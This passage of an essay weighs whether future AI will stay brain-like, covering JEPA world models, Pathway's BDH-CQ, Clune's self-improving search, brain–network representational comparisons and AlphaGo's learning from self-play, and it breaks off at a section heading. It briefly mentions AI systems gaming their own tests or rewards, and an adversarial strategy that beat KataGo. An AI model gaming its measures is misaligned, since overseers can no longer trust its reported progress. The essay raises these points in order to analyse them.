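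LeCun's answer starts with the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts every pixel of the next moment in a video has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move, but a JEPA model doesn't. One network, E, turns the visible part of the video, x, and the hidden part, y, into separate lists of numbers. A second network, P, predicts the second list from the first. Training reduces the squared difference between P(E(x)) and E(y), so the model can leave out the leaves and keep the fact that a car is coming. The training procedure has to prevent E from producing the same list for everything, because that could reduce this difference to zero.

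He wants to use such networks to build a world model, which predicts the results of an action. A second system would act, learn from what happens by reinforcement learning, and try out possible actions in the world model before choosing one. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move particular objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, wants to extend this kind of planning beyond physical tasks, for example to the many smaller steps in launching a product. So far, planning with world models has worked only on fairly short and specific tasks.

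World models might not replace LLMs even if LeCun is right about their value. Google DeepMind, which also makes LLMs, announced plans for large world models at the start of 2025. JEPA changes what a network learns to predict, and V-JEPA 2 uses transformers, so an LLM company could adopt the idea without starting again. LeCun also makes the stronger claim that LLMs cannot reach human level without this idea. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disagrees. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told the journalist Kantrowitz that the debate over text models was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Both men have a financial interest in their positions, because Brockman is selling products and LeCun is funding a start-up, so their confidence is weak evidence.

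Some sceptics are less specific about what should come next. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an interviewer that AI had returned to an "age of research" after five years of scaling. He thinks new ideas are necessary, which is a weaker claim than saying they should come from the brain.

### A small, cheap puzzle-solver

The AI company Pathway has built a working but limited alternative. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 150 million weights from a family they call "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". The model borrows some of the brain's general features, such as local interaction between units, activity in only a few units at once and a memory that keeps changing.

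BDH-CQ was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The model reads the demonstrations one at a time and updates a memory S after each, replacing S with U(S, D), where D is the latest demonstration and U is a function learned in training. It then places the new grid in a workspace H and repeatedly replaces H with F(H, S), where F is another learned function. After a fixed number of rounds, it converts H into an answer. Its weights do not change while it solves a puzzle. Unlike a typical reasoning LLM, which writes out its intermediate steps as text, BDH-CQ keeps them as numbers.

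BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles, or 29.5%, with two attempts allowed at each. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on one GPU, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at about 11 times the cost, after allowing for a price cut. The best LLMs score far higher. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. That is more than three times BDH-CQ's score at about 740 times the cost, though the comparison is rough because the foundation verifies scores on puzzles it does not publish.

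Even the cost comparison makes BDH-CQ look better than it should. Pathway trained it on ARC-style puzzles, while Luna and Gemini also write programs, translate and answer questions about law. It would be fairer to compare BDH-CQ with a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles.

Further tests show that BDH-CQ can learn a rule from demonstrations but does not always apply it successfully to much larger cases. After seeing shapes extended by one to three squares, it correctly extended them by up to eight. It did much worse at sorting bars by height. After demonstrations with two to four bars, it was almost perfect with five, but it got only 8 of 24 answers right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate run with eight bars, it got none of 24 right, then 13 after one demonstration with eight bars.

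Engdahl and colleagues say an independent audit reproduced the score, but the auditors were co-authors from outside Pathway. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, says he replicated the result, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. Outsiders will find it harder to judge how much the brain-inspired parts contribute, because Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret. The company plans to build a version with 600 billion weights, 4,000 times as many as the current one. That will be a much better test, since many designs that do well on small tasks have not kept up with transformers at large scale.

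### Build in the ability to discover

The reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton is the main influence on people who would rather not copy the brain's details. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, these methods overtake methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program.

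Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He also tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe what minds contain, such as ideas of space, objects or symmetry. Because the world is endlessly complex, *The Bitter Lesson* recommends building in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. Sutton writes that "we want AI agents that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered.

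LLMs owe their success to enormous computation and a general learning method, in line with the lesson, but they depart from it by learning mostly from text that records human discoveries. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Sutton and the AI researcher David Silver have since called for agents that improve by acting and learning from feedback.

Sutton's lesson counts against Byrnes less than it may appear to. If the cortex runs one general learning procedure, copying that procedure builds in the ability to discover. The lesson does count against copying the brain's special-purpose circuits one by one. It also gives only indirect support to the idea that AI will find designs people would not have thought of. People invented backpropagation and the transformer, the general methods that won, and computers then supplied the scale. To find such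 designs, somebody has to apply search and learning to the methods themselves.

### Automating the whole search

Jeff Clune's AI-generating algorithms would search for network designs, learning rules and training environments, which he calls the three pillars of the plan.

The pillars form two nested processes. In the inner process, an AI with a particular design and learning rule trains in some environment. The outer process measures how well many such AIs perform, changes their designs, rules and environments, and repeats the cycle. The third pillar matters because a learner gains nothing from tasks it has already mastered or cannot begin to do. The outer process therefore has to keep producing tasks that are just difficult enough, as evolution did when predators and prey each improved in response to the other.

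This removes more human assumptions than ordinary architecture search, in which people usually fix the learning rule and the task. It also takes much more compute. If one training run takes C units of compute, trying N designs in M environments takes N × M × C. C is large for a design that only becomes useful after long training, and a shorter run may make that design look like a failure. Clune was aware of how much compute this would take and expected people to find shortcuts that evolution did not have. But each shortcut brings back some of the human bias that limits ordinary architecture search.

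Clune is now a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company led by the AI researcher Richard Socher that aims to build AI that improves itself. The venture-capital firm GV co-led a $650 million investment in the company at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV says the planned system will run experiments, identify its own weaknesses, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. The first goal is an AI with the ability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on the science of AI before turning to medicine, batteries and fusion.

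A system that writes its own tests might get better at those tests and little else, so it matters who checks its progress. GV is describing a plan rather than results, and as an investor it has good reason to be favourable.

GV also uses the comparison between birds and aircraft. The comparison is a good reason to think that intelligence doesn't have to work as it does in the brain, but a poor argument for designs beyond human imagination, because human engineers designed the aircraft. They also had a theory of lift and drag to guide them, and we have no equally good theory of intelligence.

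### How much the size of the space proves

People who expect designs very unlike the brain often argue that human brains are all very similar and cover only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. It would be a remarkable coincidence, they say, if all the best designs resembled them.

Brain-like programs are plausibly a tiny fraction of all possible programs. There are 2ⁿ possible programs of n bits, and every bit that a requirement fixes halves the number left. If being brain-like fixed just 100 bits, only about one program in 10³⁰ would qualify. But similar counting shows that nearly all programs do nothing useful, so the brain-like ones could still include a large share of the designs that work. To find out whether they do, we would need some idea of how common good designs are among brain-like programs and among the different kinds of other programs.

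The amount of computing each test takes also matters. If a fraction p of candidates are good and each test takes c GPU-hours, a random search takes c/p GPU-hours on average to find a good one. If one design in a million is good and each test takes ten GPU-hours, the search takes 10 million GPU-hours, which a large laboratory could supply. If only one in a trillion is good, it takes 10 trillion, which nobody could supply.

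Automated design provides some evidence about p for designs close to those people already know. A system called ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments using about 20,000 GPU-hours and found 105 better-performing designs, according to *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026), a Russian press report. That is about one success per 17 experiments, or roughly one per 190 GPU-hours. The best design's average score was 0.97 percentage points higher than the starting model's. But ASI-Arch was varying one existing family of networks, so its success rate is very little evidence about designs far from anything human.

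A real search isn't random. An LLM that has read the research literature can skip most of the useless candidates, which could raise p enormously. But the same knowledge may also keep it from trying the designs least like existing ones, and nobody knows how to prevent that without losing the benefit.

The argument from the space of minds is stronger over the long run. As computation gets cheaper, searches can go further from known designs. Evolution is a constrained process, so it would be surprising if it had found the best mind that physics allows. One could reasonably expect the first general AI to be a neural network and much later AI to be very different.

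### Altman's bet

In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a more modest prediction that may matter sooner. He said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", one that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one item at a time while keeping a memory of what came before, and was a leading design for language before the transformer. Altman suggested using AI to help find the new architecture.

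Dubach notes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Altman was speaking to a room of students. He was very probably speaking at the opening of TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford, on 14 February 2026. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) covers the talk but does not mention the remark about architecture.

Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took Altman's bet as an admission that LLMs will not lead to general AI, and contrasted it with his claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build it. But Altman also told the students at TreeHacks that current sophomores would graduate into a world with AGI, The Stanford Daily reports. Also at Stanford, he called it "quite misguided" to bet against the scaling of LLMs, though he granted that they seem much worse than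 people at very long tasks that need good judgement (The Decoder, *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*). He seems to expect LLMs to keep improving and to help find something much better, so Marcus is wrong to read the bet as a concession that the present approach has failed.

Dubach goes further than Altman and claims that mathematicians have proved a ceiling for the transformer. In one result, attention compares every item in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length quadruples the work, and there is probably no exact shortcut. Long texts therefore require a lot of computation, but this does not prevent a transformer from producing a new idea. Another result, as Dubach describes it, is that any language model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes produce false statements, so a new architecture would have the same limit.

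Dubach is more convincing about how a successor might arrive. Companies already sell models that mix attention with layers that need less computation, which carry a compact memory forward much as an LSTM did. AI21's Jamba has one attention layer for every seven of these lighter layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one for every three. He also argues that the transformer won because it ran well on GPUs, so any replacement has to suit the available hardware too. These models look much more like the gradual mixing Greenblatt expects than the sudden arrival Byrnes fears.

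People invented both designs in Altman's precedent, the LSTM and the transformer, and both are neural networks that learn by backpropagation. Another gain of the same size could come from an equally familiar kind of change, even if an AI thought of it first.

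## How closely artificial networks match brains

When the transformer replaced the LSTM, AI became much more capable and less like the brain. An LSTM is a recurrent network, whose units feed their activity back into the network. Brains are full of such loops. According to *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, brain-inspired recurrent networks seemed to be the way forward a decade ago, until the transformer changed the field's direction. This is evidence against Mumford's impression that AI improves by becoming more brain-like, but it doesn't refute him, because the transformer's representations could still resemble the brain's.

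### Wiring

In a transformer, signals pass through the layers once, from input to output. An LLM writes a sentence by adding a word to the text, then running again on the longer text. The text serves as working memory, which the brain maintains through its own continuing activity. In practice, programs store the numbers computed for earlier words, but only to avoid computing them again.

A transformer also does not track the passage of time. It labels each word with its position in the text, whereas the brain tracks time through constantly changing activity. According to The Transmitter, ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program.

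Individual neurons are far more complicated than artificial units. A maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs whose only function is to signal, by firing faster, how far the body has stretched. An artificial unit's output can represent that firing rate, but it leaves out the exact timing of the pulses. Neurons also do some of their computing in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. So we can't learn much from comparing the number of units in a network with the number of neurons in a brain.

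The brain's synapses also strengthen and weaken throughout life, sometimes only briefly. Chemicals called neuromodulators spread through whole brain regions and change how those regions respond over seconds to minutes. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," the neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine. An LLM's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so it adapts only through the text in its context window.

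Transformers use attention, which would be difficult for neurons to carry out. An ordinary artificial unit multiplies activity by a weight, which a synapse can store, but attention multiplies activity by activity. If the current word's numbers are (2, 1) and an earlier word's are (3, −1), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Both lists change with every text, so no synapse could store them. A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 such pairs, and every attention layer scores them all. Even if neurons can multiply a few signals, as Mumford suggests, nobody has shown that the cortex does so on this scale.

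Nobody knows how many of these differences matter. In preliminary work, Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. This suggests that some biological detail is useful, but it does not show that LLMs need it. Recurrence is returning to AI, partly because transformers use so much energy. However, the new recurrent designs rely on operations that are easy for a digital computer and have no clear counterpart in neural circuits. Engineers seem to be choosing designs that run well on their chips, which makes networks more like brains in some cases and less like them in others.

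### The learning rule

Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and neuroscientists have long argued about whether the brain could do anything like it. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 0.5 and −2, and the outputs miss their targets by 1 and 0.1. Backpropagation gives the hidden unit an error of 0.5 × 1 + (−2) × 0.1 = 0.3. This calculation sends each output's error backwards through the same weight that carried the signal forwards. A chemical synapse essentially carries signals one way, so the brain would need a separate return path with matching strengths, and it would have to update that path whenever the forward connections changed. It would also have to keep a record of its forward activity until the error arrived, while continuing to see, move and think.

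Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, raised objections like these in 1989. Defenders of the comparison have since found ways to loosen the requirements. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if errors return through fixed random weights, because the forward weights adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. However, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that such methods did much worse than backpropagation on difficult image tasks. Another proposal is that feedback connections in the cortex carry predictions, and each synapse learns from a local mismatch between prediction and signal. Under some conditions, this approximates backpropagation.

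No experiment has settled which of these, if any, the cortex uses. The evidence is compatible both with a brain that approximates backpropagation and with Byrnes's idea of a powerful learning method that nobody has found. The match between reinforcement learning and the dopamine system is much better established, but it covers only learning from reward.

### Measuring a match in representations

Comparing representations is more practical, because researchers can show the same material to a brain and a network. For language, volunteers read or listen to stories while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. An LLM processes the same stories, and researchers record the activity of its units. They use some of the stories to fit a weighted sum of the units' activity that predicts the response at each recorded spot in the brain. They then predict the brain's responses to the remaining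 stories and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model's predictions would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) estimate the highest achievable correlation by predicting each person's brain activity from other people's, then divide the model's correlation by this limit, called the noise ceiling. For example, a model with a correlation of 0.45 and a ceiling of 0.60 scores 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. Squaring that score gives the share of the predictable variation that the model explains, about 56%.

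The fitting step can pick out and reweight whatever is useful in the network, so a high score shows that the network contains the right information in an accessible form, but not that it computes that information as the brain does. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that a network is three-quarters like a brain. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, point out that networks with very different designs get similar scores, especially when the fitting is flexible. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) concludes that there is no criterion yet for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

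AlKhamissi and colleagues found two reasons for caution in their own tests. When they kept whole topics out of the fitting data, the raw scores of trained models on one dataset halved, so some of the apparent match had come from having sentences on the same topic in both the fitting and test data. Even with this stricter test, networks with random weights scored about half as well as trained ones. Almost any untrained design that combined information from several words scored higher than designs that used only the last word, so a good part of the score may reflect something as basic as using context.

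### Better vision, worse match

In 2012 a network called AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom by recognising objects in photographs. About a year later, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in such networks responded to images much as neurons do in a monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a region that helps it recognise objects. A network that had learned only to name objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict the neurons' responses. For years afterwards, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better models of IT.

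Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, show that the relationship between a network's accuracy and its match to the brain has reversed. On a public benchmark of monkey recordings, the match improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, then worsened as accuracy rose further. At about 70% accuracy, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses.

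Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of published image networks against a second set of recordings, in which monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes. Of these, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. The match with IT again rose and then fell as accuracy increased. EVA-02, a superhuman network from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data predicted the match among the less accurate networks, but nothing the researchers checked, including size, data and type of architecture, predicted it among the more accurate ones.

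A third comparison suggests a reason. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs they thought were important for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest network captured about half of the variation in the human marks, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Some of those relied on background textures or watermarks.

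Linsley and colleagues call such strategies novel and often inscrutable. Some are shortcuts that people could easily understand once they noticed them, such as using a watermark in internet photographs to identify an object. But ordinary architectures also learned to improve their accuracy with background statistics that no person uses, which is closer to what people mean by an alien concept.

The mismatch can also be repaired. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the parts of the image that people had marked, the networks matched IT neurons significantly better. The decline therefore probably has more to do with the networks' training data and what the training rewarded than with their architecture.

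### Language models stop getting closer

LLMs prompted similar early enthusiasm. Around 2021, several groups reported that the models' representations could predict activity in the brain's language network, a set of regions mostly in the left hemisphere that respond to language but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) treated this as evidence of at least some correspondence, though not a one-to-one match.

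AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked that correspondence through training in eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared 34 snapshots of their training with five sets of brain recordings. For about the first 128 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the models matched the brain no better than untrained ones. The match then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level for the rest of the 300 billion training tokens. Larger models did not reliably match the brain better when the comparison used the same number of units from each model.

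The match improved as the models mastered grammar and then levelled off, but their knowledge of the world and common-sense reasoning kept improving long afterwards. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) describes a similar pattern with a different measure, the gap between how well a model predicts activity in the brain's two hemispheres. This gap opened between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, just as the model began to write well-formed prose, and did not track the model's scores in mathematics or reasoning.

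The models' behaviour moved away from people's more clearly than their representations did. People slow down at words they find hard to predict. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the models' prediction errors with the reading times of 180 people and found that the errors followed the same pattern early in training. Later, the models became better than people at predicting the next word, and the resemblance weakened, since a model may predict words that still slow readers down.

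The plateau is limited evidence about reasoning, because the language network may not be where the brain reasons. Brain damage can destroy a person's language and leave their mathematical ability intact. An LLM that gets better at mathematics could therefore become more like some other part of the brain without changing these scores. The models were also small and were not trained with the reinforcement learning used for current reasoning models, so the best systems of 2026 may not follow the same curve.

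The features that language models share with the brain seem to help them, at least with grammar. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to match brain recordings poorly while preserving their ability to predict text. Those models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than control models that had kept their match to the brain. Training a model to match the brain more closely improved its results in many cases.

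### One shared picture of the world

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain such matches. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on one shared model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the name to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who know outside objects only by their shadows. In the hypothesis, images and text correspond to the shadows, and a capable enough network would infer the reality behind them.

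Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision network picked out the ten most similar pictures, and a language model did the same for the captions. The score was the average share of the ten that appeared in both lists. More capable language models tended to agree better with vision networks.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, reran this test and found only modest agreement. One typical pair of models scored 0.135, meaning they shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten. When the researchers drew the neighbours from 15 million pictures, the score dropped to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures. With so many candidates, the vision network's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

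A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give (10 out of 15 million), so the two models clearly have something in common. Koepke and colleagues find that the models agree on broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Neither richer captions nor stronger language models removed the difference.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that part of the original trend was also a statistical artefact. Some measures of similarity rise when networks have more units per layer, even if the networks have nothing in common. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score, and with more pairs a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

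To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, and repeat the comparison many times. They take the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and convert the real score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. By Koepke and colleagues' argument, even this agreement is about broad categories, because the ten nearest pictures out of about a thousand are not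 very near.

Researchers still disagree about whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues find that it levels off for recent language models in the original test. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. Even then, vision and language models match each other much less closely than two vision models or two language models do. A more capable model may well get somewhat closer to the shared picture without ever reaching it.

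*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if capable models and brains converge on the same representation, larger models should match brain recordings better. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not find this in the language network, and the vision results of Linsley and colleagues suggest the opposite trend.

### Shared worlds or shared circumstances

Bosch and colleagues offer a different explanation, the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, which holds that two systems develop similar representations to the extent that they have similar inputs, goals and constraints. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red. By this account, a network trained on photographs that people took and labels that people chose resembles a human brain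 because its training data reflect what people see and what matters to them.

The two hypotheses differ most over what a mismatch means. On the Platonic view, there is one best representation, so a system that departs from it has made an error or has not finished learning. On the Umwelt view, the departure may be a good solution to a different problem. Animals support Bosch and colleagues here, since echolocation works well for bats even though it differs from human sight. But animals have small brains and limited experience, and a defender of the Platonic view could say that convergence only appears with much larger brains and much more experience. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bigger brain would give a bee human representations, though they admit that this is a theoretical question.

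Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) report the largest relevant test in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They showed 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 vision networks and calculated how similarly each network represented each pair of pictures. They then broke each network's similarities down into 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals or one that is high for food, and measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other networks. A score of 1 would mean that a dimension appeared in all of them. The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical agreement of about 0.84 between repeated runs of the same network.

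People could understand most of the shared dimensions. Human raters could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Networks with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting activity in monkey IT cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). This supports the idea, which Pierucci and colleagues describe, that features common to many networks are the most likely to match the brain. But the dimensions found in only one network were just as important to how that network organised its pictures, so a large part of each network remains unfamiliar.

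Mahner and colleagues compared 64 networks that had learned the same task from the same images, including 34 convolutional networks and 21 transformers, and found that the amount of sharing did not differ significantly between architectures. A network's size and accuracy didn't predict the amount of sharing either. The training task did matter in one group of otherwise identical networks, where those trained to recognise objects and scenes shared the most. In a small separate comparison, a network trained only on faces shared about half as much as networks trained on varied objects.

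These results fit the Umwelt view slightly better, because narrow experience led to less similarity. They do not rule out the Platonic view, which concerns broad experience. People engineered all 162 networks and trained them on tasks people find useful, so we can't tell from them what a system with a very different history would learn. Bosch and colleagues suggest trying smell, echolocation and unusual training goals. Without such tests, their own hypothesis is too easy to defend, since almost any match or mismatch can be explained by some shared or unshared constraint.

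### Familiar concepts in an unfamiliar machine

Many units in the early layers of image networks detect edges, as cells in the visual cortex do. Edges are an efficient way to describe natural images, so very different systems would learn to detect them. This likeness is therefore no reason to expect the systems to have the same wiring or learning rule. People who expect AI to stay brain-like sometimes do treat shared representations as evidence that designs will converge too, and Cannell argued this way from the likeness between image networks and the visual cortex.

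If anything, the evidence counts against the inference. Convolutional networks and transformers process images quite differently, yet both share about the same number of object dimensions with other networks. If such different architectures can learn the same broad categories, we can infer little about a network's architecture from finding those categories in it. *Reality and Practice* makes the related point that the mathematics behind the Platonic hypothesis describes convergence on which things occur together in the data, and does not require an ideal form behind them.

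A machine with an alien design could therefore learn familiar concepts. If a search program found a learning method that no person would have proposed, a machine trained with it on human photographs and text might still group dogs with wolves and chairs with tables. This is an extrapolation, because every network in these comparisons uses deep learning, and a less similar design might group things differently. Machines with familiar designs can also learn unfamiliar concepts, as happened on a small scale when ordinary image networks learned to rely on features people ignore.

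So a machine with an alien design can still have familiar concepts, which probably depend more on what it learns from than on its design. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments, or through senses that people lack, would be less likely to share our concepts, even if it were an ordinary transformer.

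## Whether human data or network design limits what AI can know

Neural networks learn many familiar concepts because they train on photographs and text that people supply. If that data also limits what they can discover, an ordinary transformer may be able to get past the limit by training on a new source of data. A new network design is necessary only if the limit comes from the network itself.

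### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Rich Sutton made the best-known case against relying on human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI companies have used, or will soon use, most of the human text good enough to improve a strong model. They add that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond present human understanding, so human writing cannot contain them. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a page about one of Sutton's talks, describes the next stage as AI systems learning through "their own interactions and observations".

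The AI they propose would learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot mostly handles short, separate conversations. It would act through software and instruments as well as text, and its reward would come from measurable results. For example, a health assistant's reward could come from changes in a user's heart rate and sleep.

Silver and Sutton think that what an AI can discover depends heavily on where its reward comes from. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and raters usually judge an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. A plan that would work for reasons the rater doesn't understand gets a low rating, so training makes such plans less likely. Imitating human reasoning has a similar drawback. An AI trained to reason like the physicists of 300 years ago would have thought in terms of Newton's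 mechanics, and imitation would never have led it to quantum theory.

This argument is persuasive about where new knowledge has to come from, but less so about how quickly AI can get it. A computer can play a game of Go in seconds, while a trial of a heart drug takes years. An AI may also learn to raise whatever number its designers measure without achieving what they wanted. The proposal doesn't require a new kind of network, since developers already use reinforcement learning to train transformers.

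### Go with and without human games

Go is the clearest test of whether human data holds a program back, because DeepMind built Go programs that learned with and without such data. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from games between human experts, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place.

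Silver told Wired magazine after the match that AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play move 37. The estimate came from a network trained on human games, which gave every legal move a probability. AlphaGo used these probabilities to decide which moves to examine, but they were not the only factor. The program added a bonus to each move's average result so far. The bonus was proportional to P × √N/(1 + n), where P is the move's probability, N is the number of trials from the position and n is the number of those trials that used the move.

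Suppose the program has run 10,000 trials, so √N is 100. A favourite move with a probability of 0.5 and 9,000 trials has a bonus of 0.5 × 100/9,001, or about 0.006. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01. Other things being equal, the program tries the unlikely move next and keeps returning to it if the results are good. Human games therefore influenced which moves AlphaGo tried first, but did not determine which moves it could find.

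Taken literally, the estimate means that if 10,000 strong players had faced that position, about one would have played the move. Move 37 was alien in that people were unlikely to propose it, but a strong player could have found it.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one beat it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human openings and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. It was slow to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once.

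Both networks in that comparison had the same design, so the improvement came from replacing human games with the program's own. This is good evidence that human data can limit a network before its design does.

Training a program on games against itself can leave gaps too. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained this way. He used a strategy that another program had found by probing KataGo for weaknesses. KataGo had probably seldom faced that strategy in training because it mostly played itself.

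People can learn at least some of what these programs discover. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that corresponded to a way of playing, and kept those that another network could learn from example positions and that were absent from human games. Four top grandmasters became better at solving positions that illustrated these concepts after studying examples along with AlphaZero's moves.

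The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The researchers also kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, so we can't use the study to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people would be unable to learn. But it does show that an idea missing from centuries of human play can still be learnable once somebody extracts it.

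### How a model can outperform its teachers

An LLM can do better than the people it learned from even without experience of its own, partly by averaging out their errors. Suppose 40% of the people who write about a question give the right answer, and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten mistakes. A writer picked at random is usually wrong, but a model that always gives the most common answer is right. Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a transformer trained on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. It played at a rating of about 1,500 when it favoured its most probable moves. Averaging can't correct a mistake that most people share.

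A model can also combine knowledge that no single person has. For one of its tests, the AI-testing group Epoch AI gives models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, which would take a person 1,300 years to read at one a day. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that solved a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, though the paper's author hadn't realized it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that a model had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

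People can easily mistake finding an old answer for producing a new one. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, had missed.

Practice against a checker comes closest to what AlphaGo Zero did. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. A model can therefore write many attempted solutions, let a program check them, and learn from the ones that pass. This can work even if no human solution exists, as long as some attempts succeed.

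### Whether practice adds abilities or reliability

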